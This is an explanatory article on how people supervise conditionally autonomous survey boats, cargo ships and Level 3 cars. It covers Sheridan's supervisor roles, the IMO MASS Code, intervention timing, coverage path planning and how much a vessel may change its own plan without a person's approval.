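# Supervisory control and the duty to intervene for conditionally autonomous vessels and vehicles

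## What supervisory control means when a machine works alone under set conditions

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits for a machine, watches it work, and steps in when needed, without steering it continuously. People run aircraft, power stations and factory robots this way. A machine with conditional autonomy performs a whole task without help, but only while stated conditions hold. A survey boat may run its own search lines in open water, a tractor may cover a field, and a car may drive itself through a motorway traffic jam. Once the conditions fail, the supervisor has to take over. The supervisor may be a driver, a ship's master, a farm worker or an operator at a desk in another country.

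### An hour on the water and an hour in traffic

Between May and July 2025, the survey company XOCEAN planned to operate up to four uncrewed boats at once, 50 to 100 nautical miles west of the Isles of Scilly. In *Uncrewed Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2025), the St Mary's harbour master told other mariners that people would manage the boats around the clock and pilot them remotely using 360-degree cameras.

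For most of an hour's survey, the pilot does not steer the boat by hand. When the same company mapped part of Lake Superior in autumn 2020, it used boats 4.5 metres long that moved at three to four knots. Each boat steered itself along a coverage path, a route planned so that its sonar passed over every part of the area. At the edge of the area, the recording stopped. Software then drew the next line along the outer edge of the strip just mapped, with a 50 per cent overlap, and loaded it into the autopilot. Nobody had to approve the line before the boat followed it. Ashore, a pilot watched live images and position data sent by satellite, and at intervals had the boat lower a probe to measure the speed of sound in the water. If another vessel came too close, the pilot could steer by hand. A surveyor watched the quality of the sonar data. Slides prepared for the company by Mallace (2021) show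 one pilot for each boat and one surveyor for three boats.

UST Media, a trade publisher, describes a boat that does not stream its cameras constantly when it is over the horizon, because satellite bandwidth is expensive. Software on board recognises nearby objects and alerts the operator, who then opens the camera feed and judges whether the boat needs to turn away. Unlike XOCEAN's pilot, who already has a picture of the scene, this operator has to build one after the alarm.

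The best account of an hour in a conditionally automated car comes from an experiment with fake automation. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, into real traffic jams in November 2024. Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road, while a professional driver hidden in front drove as an automated system would. The researchers told the assessors that while the system was on, they could take their hands off the wheel, their feet off the pedals and their eyes off the road. They only had to be ready for a takeover request, the machine's signal that a person must take control.

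The eight sessions averaged 73 minutes. In total, the experimenters issued 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, and the assessors took over another 43 times without a request. This was about nine requests and four voluntary takeovers an hour. The experimenters triggered some requests at random, so these figures don't indicate how often a production car would need its driver. Between requests, the assessors kept checking their mirrors. They also looked for the reason behind each request and took over when they thought the car was holding up traffic. "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work," one said. He attributed his alertness to his profession, and another assessor thought ordinary drivers would check their mirrors less.

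### Sheridan's five roles

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to make supervisory control a field of study. One early motive was the delay in operating remote arms and vehicles over a slow link. In the 1960s, operators had to make a small move, wait for the picture to catch up, and move again. Sheridan recalls in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that he and William Ferrell published a solution in 1967, in which the operator sends the remote machine a goal and the machine uses its own sensors to reach it. The method also helped when there was no delay but the machine had to react faster than a distant person could, for instance to avoid dropping an object. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) extended the idea to underwater search and recovery.

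The term "supervisory control" comes from the workplace, where a supervisor gives staff general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, distinguish a strict sense of the term from a looser one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by itself by reading its sensors, acting, reading the result and correcting, as a survey boat does when it returns to its line after a gust of wind. The looser sense also includes computers that only condense data for a display, or that break a person's command into detailed actions without checking the outcome. Both differ from direct control. OECI, an American ocean exploration institute, contrasts an uncrewed boat on a pre-planned mission, which someone ashore watches for disruption, with a tethered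 underwater robot whose thrusters and arms may need a person's commands in real time.

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five roles. Planning is deciding what the computer should control and when it should stop. For the survey boat, this includes choosing the area, the overlap and the weather in which to recall it. Instructing is programming those decisions into the machine. Monitoring is checking whether the automation is working satisfactorily, and it includes small adjustments that leave the automation running, such as changing the target speed. Intervening is interrupting automatic control to stop one task and start another, or to deal with an emergency by hand. Learning is using experience to plan better next time. For example, after ice blocked the only air intake of one boat's generator on Lake Superior, the crew fitted a lower one before sending the boat out again.

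The roles run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a loop with hardly any delay, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and learning changes plans only slowly. A person need not fill every role. In Sheridan and Hennessy's example of a nuclear power plant, electronics trigger the emergency safeguards in an extreme fault, while human operators take the follow-up actions and manage lesser failures. A six-part version of the list published by HFES, a professional society for human factors research, puts diagnosing problems between monitoring and intervening. The car experiment supports adding diagnosis, because several assessors who saw a request but no danger immediately began searching for the cause and were unsettled when they could see none.

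Sheridan's account covers what a supervisor does but not whether the supervisor may ever stop monitoring, so conditional autonomy needs its own definitions on that point.

### Conditional autonomy on the road

The usual terms for cars come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering society's standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Level 3 is "conditional driving automation". The levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens on it.

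At Level 2 the system both steers and controls speed, and the driver does the rest of the driving task. According to a law firm's summary of the standard, Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver must also perform the whole task immediately whenever the need arises. At Level 3 the system performs the whole task while it is engaged, and the driver becomes what the standard calls a fallback-ready user. A European glossary entry, FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), describes this person as qualified and able to operate the vehicle, and "receptive" both to requests to intervene and to evident vehicle failures.

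Being receptive demands less than watching. A fallback-ready user can be receptive while reading a message, but not while asleep. The mention of evident failures means that the user cannot always wait for a request. If part of the suspension breaks and the car lurches, the user has to respond even though no request has appeared.

Level 4 does not require a fallback-ready user. Within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is designed to work, a Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a safer state by itself if something goes wrong. A passenger may therefore sleep, unlike the driver of a Level 2 car, who must keep watching the road.

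The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is sharp on paper, but Bazilinskyy and colleagues argue that it blurs in practice, since their assessors treated a Level 3 system much as they would a Level 2 one. The assessors were eight experts thinking aloud for a researcher, so their behaviour is weak evidence about ordinary drivers on a long commute, but it does show that permission to look away does not by itself change what people do. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also report that some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, costly hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work, and that some may go straight to Level 4.

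### Conditional autonomy at sea

Shipping gained its own definition in 2026, when the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The code is not mandatory, but IMO invited governments to give effect to it from 1 July of that year. It covers cargo ships, and IMO also asks governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to vessels under 500 gross tonnage.

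IMO calls processes or equipment autonomous if their makers have designed and verified them to, "under specified conditions, determine control action(s) without human intervention". A control action can be gathering information, analyzing it, making a decision or carrying one out. The definition differs from the SAE levels in two ways. It applies to individual processes or pieces of equipment, so one ship may have autonomous fire detection and a human helmsman. It also requires verification, so a system that works without human help does not qualify unless it has been shown to be able to.

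The definition does not include a fallback-ready user, but IMO adds one elsewhere. It states that the crew and remote operators who manage such a ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" from its autonomous functions, and that a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation. The code therefore does not provide for a cargo ship with nobody standing by, the nautical counterpart of a Level 4 car.

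### Why autonomy may be a yes-or-no matter

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, call equipment automatic if it can function without human intervention under specified conditions, and autonomous only if someone has designed and verified it to run without human assistance. A person may still need to attend to automatic equipment, but not to autonomous equipment while its conditions hold. This view differs from the one that levels of autonomy suggest, in which autonomy is a quantity that builds up.

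Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, use a ship's autopilot to explain the difference between automatic and autonomous operation. On an empty sea, where the operator knows there will be no chance of a collision for long enough, the autopilot is autonomous. Among obstacles it is automatic, because the operator has to keep judging whether it is still safe to leave it on. If it is connected to an anti-collision radar that gives the alarm early enough, it is autonomous again until the alarm sounds. The autopilot steers the same way in all three cases, and the label depends on whether the operator can safely stop watching, which is a yes-or-no question.

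They also object that an officer on watch cannot tell from a number on the existing scales whether it is safe to leave the bridge. The scales measure different things. An earlier IMO scheme mixed the amount of automation with whether the crew is on board, which in their view affects only how quickly a person can respond, not how autonomous the vessel is. The ten-level scale of Sheridan and Verplank mostly describes stages in a decision, and the human remains effectively in control up to level 6.

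IMO's new code still describes an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently "to a varying degree". The two views can be reconciled because a ship runs many processes at once. Rødseth and Wennersberg themselves note that fire protection may have to be autonomous for a whole voyage while navigation is autonomous only in some waters. The ship as a whole can be more or less autonomous even though each process, at any given moment, either needs a watcher or does not.

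A harder problem is the word "trusted", on which their argument depends. Reliability comes in degrees, and somebody has to decide how reliable a radar alarm must be before an operator may turn away from the screen. One of the 2021 paper's four degrees of automation, "partial", covers a machine that can manage for a while but cannot calculate for how long. The 2023 paper counts that case as operator control. This is a sensible rule for watchkeeping, since a person who cannot know when help will be needed has to stay close, but the two-way split leaves out information about what machines can do.

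It also distinguishes whether someone is watching from whether someone has to watch. XOCEAN's pilots keep a constant watch. The boat is automatic if it needs that watch to be safe, however rarely the pilots touch the controls. If it could warn them in time, it is autonomous and the watch is an extra precaution.

### Four powers that go by the name of control

A company that promises "human control" of its machine may mean any of several things, which differ in what the person must do.

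The mildest form of supervisory control is approving a plan. The supervisor checks the route or search pattern before the machine sets off, when there is time to think. Approval covers only what the plan specifies. On Lake Superior, the client specified the overlap between lines and the software drew each line from that rule, so people had approved a method rather than the track the boat would follow.

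Vetoing an action means stopping something the machine is about to do or has begun to do. Sheridan and Hennessy give the example of a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reverses the closing doors. A veto works only if the person learns of the action early enough, and it supplies no alternative. That is safe for a lift, because its doors can stay open, but a boat whose turn is vetoed keeps moving, perhaps towards whatever the turn was meant to avoid. Rødseth and Wennersberg hold that when the person's role is to veto what the automation proposes, the person is still in control and the system is not autonomous.

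A supervisor can also adjust a limit, for example by lowering the top speed in fog or moving the boundary of the area the boat may enter. The machine continues to control itself within the new limit. Sheridan treats such changes as part of monitoring because they do not interrupt the automation.

Taking the controls is the most demanding of these powers. The IMO calls it override and defines it as taking over functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. The person must then steer as well as exercise judgement, which requires situational awareness, meaning the ability to perceive what is around the machine, understand it and anticipate what comes next. A remote pilot also needs a working link to the machine.

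Someone may hold one of these powers without the others. An owner who approves a route in the morning and then goes out of contact has exercised control in one sense, but can do nothing about a yacht that crosses it at noon.

### The time it takes and the time there is

A power to intervene is of little use if the supervisor cannot act in time. Rødseth and colleagues define two durations to describe this problem. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest the supervisor needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time the machine can stay safe after its request to the supervisor. For the arrangement to be sound, T_DL must exceed T_MR. They use worst cases for both because averages would let the arrangement fail whenever a slow response coincided with a fast-moving problem.

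The time a supervisor needs to respond depends heavily on where they are and what they are doing. Rødseth and colleagues give rough estimates of one minute for crew who are awake but busy with something else, and 20 minutes for crew who have to be woken and brought to the bridge. The same ship on the same sea might therefore be safe to leave alone by day but not at night, even with the same software.

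The intervention window is the period in which a person's action can still prevent harm. It can open before the machine makes any request, since a supervisor may notice trouble first, as the Dutch assessors often believed they had. It can also close well before the harm occurs. A ship that needs half a mile to stop cannot avoid the rocks by stopping once they are nearer than that, and a supervisor who reaches the controls later is too late to prevent the collision.

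### Meaningful human control

Even a supervisor with every power and enough time to use it might have little real control if nobody involved properly understands the machine's behaviour. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven address this problem in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), a paper prompted largely by the debate over autonomous weapons. They set two conditions for meaningful human control.

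The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The owners of a survey boat have good reason not to tear up fishing nets. A boat that holds its line perfectly through a field of nets therefore fails the condition, even if a pilot is on watch but cannot see the nets. The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's conduct be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A driver who mistakes a Level 2 car for a Level 3 one is not such a person, though an engineer at the manufacturer might be.

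A hand on the wheel is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. This makes the account useful for conditional autonomy, where there is usually no hand on the wheel. One objection is that people's reasons conflict, so if the car should respond to "the relevant reasons", someone has to specify whose reasons those are. For example, a driver late for work wants to go faster, the law sets a speed limit, and residents along the road would like less noise.

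Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio answered in 2020, in a paper on vehicles that switch between manual and automated driving. They order reasons by how close each is to the vehicle's behaviour, from the driver's intention to overtake now, through the driver's plans for the journey, to society's norms. Designers can then state which of these reasons a vehicle responds to, and a car that will not speed for an impatient driver may be under better human control than one that will. Their answer makes the condition much more precise, but they do not say which reason should prevail when two conflict. The people who set the machine's limits have to make that moral and legal choice beforehand.

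## Deciding what the machine may plan and change without approval

Before a survey boat leaves harbour, someone has to decide which parts of its route the software may plan, and which it may change at sea without approval. Not every change needs the same treatment, because swerving around a buoy and returning to a missed patch of seabed carry different risks and leave a person very different amounts of time to think.

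### From an area to a set of lines

Take a block of sea 4 km long and 2 km wide, and a boat whose sonar maps a strip of seabed 80 m wide. Surveyors call this width the swath. If neighbouring strips are to overlap by 25 per cent, the planner multiplies the swath by the part that does not overlap:

spacing = 80 m × (1 − 0.25) = 60 m

Dividing 2,000 m by 60 m gives 33.3, which the planner rounds up to 34 lines. Thirty-three lines would just reach both edges if the boat held every line perfectly, so the extra line provides a small margin. At 4 knots, or about 2 metres a second, each line takes about 32 minutes and the block takes about 18 hours, not counting turns.

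The 80 m figure holds at only one depth. Kiessling, Torroba and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Non-Myopic Layered Bayesian Optimization For Large-Scale Bathymetric Informative Path Planning*, simulated a sonar with a 90-degree opening angle. Over a flat bottom, its swath is twice as wide as the sonar's height above the seabed, so an 80 m swath implies 40 m of water. Where the water is only 30 m deep, the swath narrows to 60 m, and swaths from lines 60 m apart no longer overlap. In shallower water, they leave gaps.

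One remedy is to place the lines one by one. The method in *Geometry-based Multi-beam Survey Line Layout Problem* (2024) tries a position for the next line, calculates the overlap with the previous strip, and narrows the search until the overlap reaches the chosen value, which is 10 per cent in the worked example. The lines are closer together towards the shallow end. Planning the lines this way before the survey requires knowing the depths, which the survey is meant to measure. The boats on Lake Superior avoided this problem because their software drew each line from the edge of the strip they had just mapped.

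Islands and wind turbines make coverage harder to plan. Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Path Planning*, a survey of 125 works, that planners with a map usually divide the open space into cells, each simple enough to cover with back-and-forth lines. Early methods produced many narrow cells. The boustrophedon method, named after the way an ox ploughs a field, merges them and starts a new cell only where an obstacle splits the open space or the parts rejoin. An islet in the middle of the example block would produce four cells: one to the south, where the long lines run unbroken, one on either side of the islet, and one to the north.

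The software must then choose the order in which to visit the cells. This is a form of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour of a set of stops. The computation grows so quickly with the number of stops that planners often settle for a good tour instead of the shortest one.

Turns come last, although they can determine which way the lines should run. If the boat ran its lines parallel to the block's short side, it would need 67 lines and 66 turns instead of 34 lines and 33 turns, for almost the same mapped distance. Some of the methods that Shen and colleagues review therefore search for the layout with the fewest straight strips. A turn onto a line 60 m away is a half circle with a radius of 30 m. *Are Current Usability Methods Viable for Unmanned Surface Vehicles?* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a field study of people who operate uncrewed boats in China,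 gives the turning radius as speed divided by rate of turn. At 4 knots, the example boat would therefore have to turn by almost 4 degrees a second. If it cannot, it has to slow down, swing wide, or skip every other line and come back for the rest. Perfect half circles would add about 25 minutes to the 18 hours, and wider turns would add more.

### A path fixed beforehand and a path updated on the way

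Much of the industry plans survey routes at a desk. According to Kiessling and colleagues, fixed back-and-forth lines are standard because they are meant to give even coverage and take a predictable time. A supervisor can also check the whole route before launch and then see on the chart if the boat departs from it. But the boat spends as long on flat mud as on rocky ground. The lines may also leave gaps where the depth changes abruptly, which surveyors discover only afterwards and need a second mission to fill.

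Kiessling and colleagues let an underwater vehicle choose its route as it goes. The software uses the sonar data collected so far to build a map and estimate the map's uncertainty. It then picks a next position expected to yield new information, and the curved path there that collects the most along the way. In simulations using real seabed data from the Swedish coast, this method produced as good a map as following fixed lines, in substantially less time. But the vehicle needs its thrusters to hold its depth, so it cannot stop and wait for a plan. If the calculation does not finish in time, the software uses a plan that looks less far ahead or, failing that, picks a random position within a set distance. A supervisor could approve that distance in advance, but not the position the software will pick.

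Updating the plan helps most when conditions change during the job. In the simulated voyages of *Coverage Path Planning for Autonomous Sailboats in Inhomogeneous and Time-Varying Oceans* (2026), a fixed path took 3,330 seconds on average to cover the area. Replanning cut this to 2,561 seconds, and to 2,331 when the software also looked one step ahead, which was 30 per cent less than the fixed path. The fixed path remained steady and efficient in stages where no part of the area was impassable. A motor boat on a calm day might gain very little from replanning.

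Software can also keep the approved path and repair only the part that a new obstacle has blocked. Shen and colleagues describe one method that divides the affected patch into as few straight strips as possible and plans a new route through all of them. Another cuts the broken path into segments and links them with safe detours. Repair works well when the damage is local, but less well when many obstacles break up the path. A repair should also be easier for a supervisor to check than a new plan, because most of the route stays the same.

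At the far end, a boat has no lasting path. Toyomoto, Oshima and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Driven Multi-USV Coverage Path Generation for Aquatic Environmental Monitoring*, point out that most systems plan the path in one layer of software and follow it in another, which makes the path hard to update in real conditions. Their method combines the two. Each boat follows a circle or an ellipse, and the software keeps changing the curve's size and position so that a coverage score stays above a prescribed level. The score is higher when the curves pass close to important points that no boat has sampled recently. They tested the method in simulation and on several real boats. Because the curves keep changing, a person could not usefully approve each one, but could approve the minimum score and the boundary of the area.

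### Avoiding obstacles on a faster clock

A coverage plan spans hours, but at 4 knots the example boat reaches an object 100 m ahead in 49 seconds. That is too little time to send a new route ashore, have someone study it and get an answer back. Boats therefore commonly have a separate layer of software that uses current sensor data to avoid obstacles.

*The Review Unmanned Surface Vehicle Path Planning* (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2020) describes how much detail each kind of planning involves. Route planning treats the boat as a point and ignores how it moves. Trajectory planning adds the boat's shape and its limits on speed and turning, and motion planning adds the forces that act on it. The closer the planning is to direct control of the rudder, the more it has to account for the boat's inertia and slow response.

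One common avoidance method, which an engineer described to Peng and colleagues, is the artificial potential field. The software treats the next waypoint as pulling the boat and each obstacle as pushing it away, more strongly at close range. It adds up the pulls and pushes and steers in the resulting direction. The calculation is fast because it leaves out the rest of the route, but this also means it can fail in ways that are obvious to a person. Operators reported that a boat may circle endlessly in patchy kelp, or stop in a narrow channel where the pushes from both banks cancel its forward drive. Water skiers may appear within 15 m, too late for the boat to respond. The software also treats a floating branch as a wall, although an experienced operator would slow down and go through it.

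Separating avoidance from survey planning protects the boat, which can turn away from danger even while the survey plan is faulty or awaiting approval. But the avoidance layer does not track coverage, so the boat can avoid every hazard and still leave part of the survey area unmapped.

### The gap a detour leaves

Suppose that on line 12 the example boat meets an anchored fishing boat and moves 60 m to one side, onto the track of a neighbouring line, for 300 m. The boat has already mapped the seabed from line 11 to within 20 m of line 12, and it will do the same from line 13 on the other side. This leaves an unmapped strip 40 m wide and 300 m long. The strip covers 1.2 hectares out of 800, but it is large enough to hide a wreck.

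Much smaller departures can open gaps too. With 20 m of overlap, two neighbouring lines can each stray 10 m in opposite directions before their strips separate. One engineer whom Peng and colleagues interviewed said his boats may stray 15 m at 10 knots, or 20 m at 12 knots, before the software corrects them, because gentle corrections save energy. In the example block, two lines that each strayed 15 m in opposite directions would leave a 10 m gap. In a river survey with lines 5 m apart, an error of more than 1 m could make the data useless. A deviation limit that keeps a boat off the rocks may therefore be too loose for the survey.

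The software could send the boat back at once, but the boat would then turn close to the fishing boat it had just avoided. It could also wait until the end of the survey. Line 12 begins about six hours into the job, so a gap left at noon would be filled around midnight. The boat might have to cross up to 4.5 km of the block to reach it, taking up to 36 minutes, with less battery charge and on a different tide. The fishing boat may have left by then, but its nets may still be there. Other mariners who have watched the boat go up and down all day would not expect it to cut across the block.

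For these reasons, returning to fill a gap is a new decision. Someone who approved 34 lines in daylight has not considered this passage at this hour. There is also time to ask for approval, because a delay in filling a gap wastes little except money and survey time, whereas a delay during an avoidance turn can cause a collision.

Some software decides for itself when to fill gaps in coverage. Shen and colleagues describe an algorithm called C\* that predicts where coverage holes will form and covers them before the robot moves on, which saves a long trip back. XOCEAN waited until a second pass to fill gaps when it surveyed 2,218 square kilometres south-west of the Isles of Scilly with five boats in the winter of 2023–24. According to Hydro International's *Autonomous bathymetric survey in the UK Atlantic*, the company completed a first pass, brought the boats in to St Mary's to resupply and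 reconfigure them, and then sent them out again to fill gaps and inspect wrecks. The area routinely had waves of up to 3.5 m that season, and the break gave people a chance to look at the data and the forecast before sending the boats back out.

### What the master approves under the IMO code

IMO's new code for autonomous cargo ships treats voyage planning, collision avoidance and route execution as separate functions, any of which may be autonomous. Its provisions on approval differ by function.

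IMO treats voyage plans supplied to the navigation system differently from plans the system develops itself. A system that receives a plan should confirm to the master that it has received it correctly, and should not be able to use the plan, or "any modification of the voyage plan", until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. A system that develops its own plan should present it in a form the master can approve, and provide a way to review and modify it. IMO does not repeat the bar on unapproved modifications for these plans. Read literally, this gives a ship that develops its own plan more freedom to change it than a ship that receives one. IMO can hardly have meant that, since a machine's own plan needs at least as much checking. The safer reading is that the master approves changes in both cases.

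During the voyage, the system should follow the route "within the predefined limits of allowable deviation" and alert the master if conditions "necessitate a deviation from the voyage plan". The wording does not restrict the alert to deviations beyond those limits, but the two provisions fit together only if it is read that way. Otherwise, even small deviations caused by wind would trigger the alert. IMO does not require the system to wait for a reply. For collision avoidance, it asks that decisions be timely, follow the collision regulations and not create another intolerable risk, and it does not mention approval.

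This works well for the fishing boat on line 12. The survey boat may turn away on its own and alert the master if it goes outside its limits. Going back for the missed strip changes the plan, so the master has to approve it.

The approval rule suits a machine that replans every few minutes much less well. If the voyage plan is the list of 34 lines, every redrawn line modifies it. A boat that replanned every five minutes would need approval about 220 times in 18 hours. If the master took two minutes over each request, the checks would take more than seven hours. The boat would also travel about 250 m during each check, four times the distance between its lines, so the master would often be approving a path that started from a place the boat had already left.

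The alternative is to write the plan as an area with rules: a boundary, a minimum depth, a line spacing, a top speed and a finishing time. Redrawing a line then counts as carrying out the plan, and the boundary becomes the limit of deviation. Elsewhere in the code, IMO asks that people be able to verify the system's decisions "as appropriate", which leaves room for this reading. A ship's flag administration can also agree to waive chapters of the navigation requirements during approval.

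A plan is harder to verify when it is a rule rather than a line on a chart. A master can check on the chart that a line clears a rock, but verifying a rule requires knowing what paths it will produce in conditions that have not yet arisen. That takes simulations and sea trials, which a master cannot run on the morning of departure. The manufacturer and the approving authority therefore do most of the real checking, and the master's approval means less than the code suggests.

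### Three ways to arrange approval

The Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024), a voluntary British code mainly for vessels under 24 m, names several ways to share decisions between a person and a vessel. A "directed" vessel acts only if a person commands or permits it. A "delegated" vessel announces what it intends to do and goes ahead unless someone objects within a set time. A "monitored" vessel decides, acts and reports what it has done. Approving limits in advance amounts to monitored control within those limits.

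The table applies these arrangements to the 18-hour survey. It assumes the boat replans every five minutes, a person needs two minutes to check a change, and a veto period lasts 30 seconds.

| Arrangement | Workload | Delay per change | What the person can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | About 220 checks, over 7 hours in total | 2 minutes, or 250 m of travel | One proposed path, as far as the chart and cameras show what is around it |
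| Approve limits in advance | One long review, then occasional alerts | None within the limits | Whether the rules are sensible, but not every path they will produce |
| Act unless vetoed | About 220 announcements, almost 2 hours in total | 30 seconds, or 60 m of travel | Whether a path looks plainly wrong |

Experiments with other robots support the concern about workload. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants monitored several drones and rated their own workload. The median score was 66 in one scenario and 72.5 in another, and it rose to 86 and 84.5 when several events happened at once. It was only 74 when simultaneous events did not force people to switch from the map to the video, so screen layout matters as well as the number of decisions. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated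 mobile robots* (2019), operators had less work when the software could change the level of autonomy than when only they could. Neither experiment involved boats or compared the three arrangements in the table, but they suggest that each extra decision a machine refers to a person uses up attention.

Under a veto, silence counts as consent, a weakness the table does not show. The machine receives no reply whether the supervisor has studied the proposal and agrees with it, has left the desk, or has lost the satellite link. Treating silence as consent is acceptable when doing nothing is the more dangerous choice, but it is the wrong default for filling a gap, because a boat that had lost contact would set off across the block at midnight with nobody watching.

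A single arrangement for the whole boat is therefore a poor choice. The Society of Maritime Industries notes that the level of control may differ between functions and change during a voyage. The survey boat could avoid collisions and report afterwards, redraw its survey lines without asking within an approved boundary and minimum depth, and ask before it returned to a gap or left the block. It should treat an unanswered request as refused. These limits would form part of its operational envelope, which covers the capabilities and limits of the whole vessel.

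Changes that are each within the approved limits can still add up to a dangerous situation. A boat might make ten small detours, each permitted, and end up close to a shore with the wind behind it and not enough charge to get home. A limit on the total time away from the plan, or a minimum reserve of charge, would prevent some of these cases, but somebody has to think of it before departure.

### How operators of uncrewed boats plan and override

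The operators studied by Peng and colleagues already work largely by approving areas. The researchers interviewed nine engineers and users, all men, about inland and nearshore work, and spent 48 hours watching boats operate on inland waters. Most of the companies had a function that fills an area with a coverage path of lines at an adjustable spacing. The operator defines the area by drawing a polygon on the map or steering the boat around the edge by hand.

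Steering around the edge takes longer, but it lets the operator check the map against the water. One engineer said that river banks can shift by 15 to 20 m between the flood and dry seasons, while most electronic maps show only one season. For a survey of harmful algae, the operator took the boat along the shoreline, checked the spiral path that the software proposed, and only then switched to automatic mode. On city rivers, two engineers follow the boat in kayaks because fishing nets and temporary closures are often missing from the maps. A person who approves a boundary on a screen many miles away does not have any of these checks.

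People also introduce errors when they edit a plan. Operators learn to stop the boat and leave automatic mode before they move a waypoint, because the rudder and engine need time to respond and a sudden change at speed can throw the boat off course. Beginners often skip this step. They also place extra waypoints by accident and notice only when the trip takes too long, so one engineer's team does not let them set waypoints on their first attempt. Stopping takes skill too, because a boat drifts; experienced operators at one company can hold a boat by hand within a 5 m radius. Edits to a plan therefore need their own check, such as a display of the old and new routes together before the change takes effect.

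Operators take over from the software for several reasons. They reported nine cases of floating debris blocking a boat, seven of fast craft coming within its 10 m buffer, and three of channels less than one and a half times the boat's width. Nobody counted the hours of operation, so these figures do not give a failure rate. Many other takeovers were a matter of preference. One engineer steers by hand on rivers less than 15 m wide because it is quicker than placing waypoints, but prefers automatic control on rivers more than 200 m wide, where a person on the bank can hardly tell the bow from the stern. A researcher who samples algae ignores the planned path and follows the live water readings. Automatic control is better at holding a straight line, so taking over mid-survey can leave gaps.

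In 2023, near the mouth of the Yangtze, a cargo ship headed towards an uncrewed boat because the ship's helmsman had fallen asleep. The boat's operator avoided a collision by waking the helmsman over the radio, without redrawing the boat's path. The operator could not have done this from a control screen that only let him approve or reject the machine's proposals.

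## Setting the operating limits and the level of supervision

When a survey boat redraws its own survey lines inside an approved boundary, its safety depends on where that boundary is set. Somebody has to write down this limit and all the others, and find out whether the boat can detect when it has crossed one, because that determines how closely a person needs to watch it.

### Limits for each system and for the whole boat

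IMO asks for limits at two levels. Each autonomous or remotely operated system has its own ODD. The vessel has an operational envelope, which includes the ODDs of all the relevant systems and also covers matters that aren't specific to one system, such as traffic, radio coverage and the division of work between people and software.

For the example boat, the ODD of the collision-avoidance system might require a working radar, waves below 2.5 m and a speed of no more than 6 knots. IMO wants designers to base such limits on a risk assessment. Designers should also list the malfunctions they can reasonably foresee, how much a person is involved, and what must be in place before anyone switches the system on. A sonar, for instance, may need a new measurement of the speed of sound before the first survey line.

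IMO also provides a model document for describing the envelope. It suggests limits on wind, visibility, current, network delay and traffic, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. The limits can change during a voyage, so a boat might run by itself on its survey lines but need a remote pilot to leave harbour.

A list of limits does not settle who acts when something happens. Fjørtoft and Rødseth, in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, deal with this by defining the envelope as a set of pairs (s, e), where s is a state the ship may be in and e is an event that can occur in that state. They wrote before IMO gave the two terms separate meanings, and use "operational envelope" as a new name for the ODD. The designer gives every pair a task and decides who performs it:

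- The automation handles some pairs alone, such as a gust that pushes the boat off its line.
- A person handles or supervises others, such as a coastguard's request to leave the area.
- For a further group, the automation tries first and a person steps in if it finds no safe answer. Patchy kelp ahead of the boat might belong here.

The last group is the hardest to staff because nobody knows beforehand which cases the software will fail to handle, so a person has to be available for all of them. If the ship leaves the listed pairs for any reason, it enters a fallback state, which Fjørtoft and Rødseth place outside the envelope.

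Five sea states, three grades of visibility, day or night, and a good or poor radio link make 60 combinations of conditions. With 20 possible events in each, the designer has 1,200 pairs of conditions and events to consider. In practice designers have to group them, and they can miss a dangerous pair in a group that looks harmless.

### What happens when the radar fails

Suppose the boat's radar fails at noon in clear weather. The collision-avoidance system has left its ODD, which required a working radar. The boat may still be inside its envelope if the owner planned for this failure and the approving authority accepted the plan. The envelope might allow the survey to continue without radar as long as visibility is at least two miles, the boat slows to 3 knots and a pilot watches the cameras continuously. IMO calls this a degraded state. At three o'clock fog comes in, the cameras no longer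 show enough, and the boat leaves its envelope.

| Situation | Collision avoidance within its ODD? | Boat within its envelope? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar working, clear weather | Yes | Yes | Normal operation |
| Radar fails, clear weather, pilot watching | No | Yes | Degraded state |
| Fog comes in, boat stops and holds position as planned | No | No | Fallback state |
| Fog comes in, boat carries on surveying | No | No | Unsafe state |

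The last two rows are alternatives. A boat becomes unsafe as soon as it leaves its envelope, unless it has entered its fallback state in time. If its engine stops while it is trying to hold position, it has gone beyond the fallback state, and IMO expects a contingency plan to take over.

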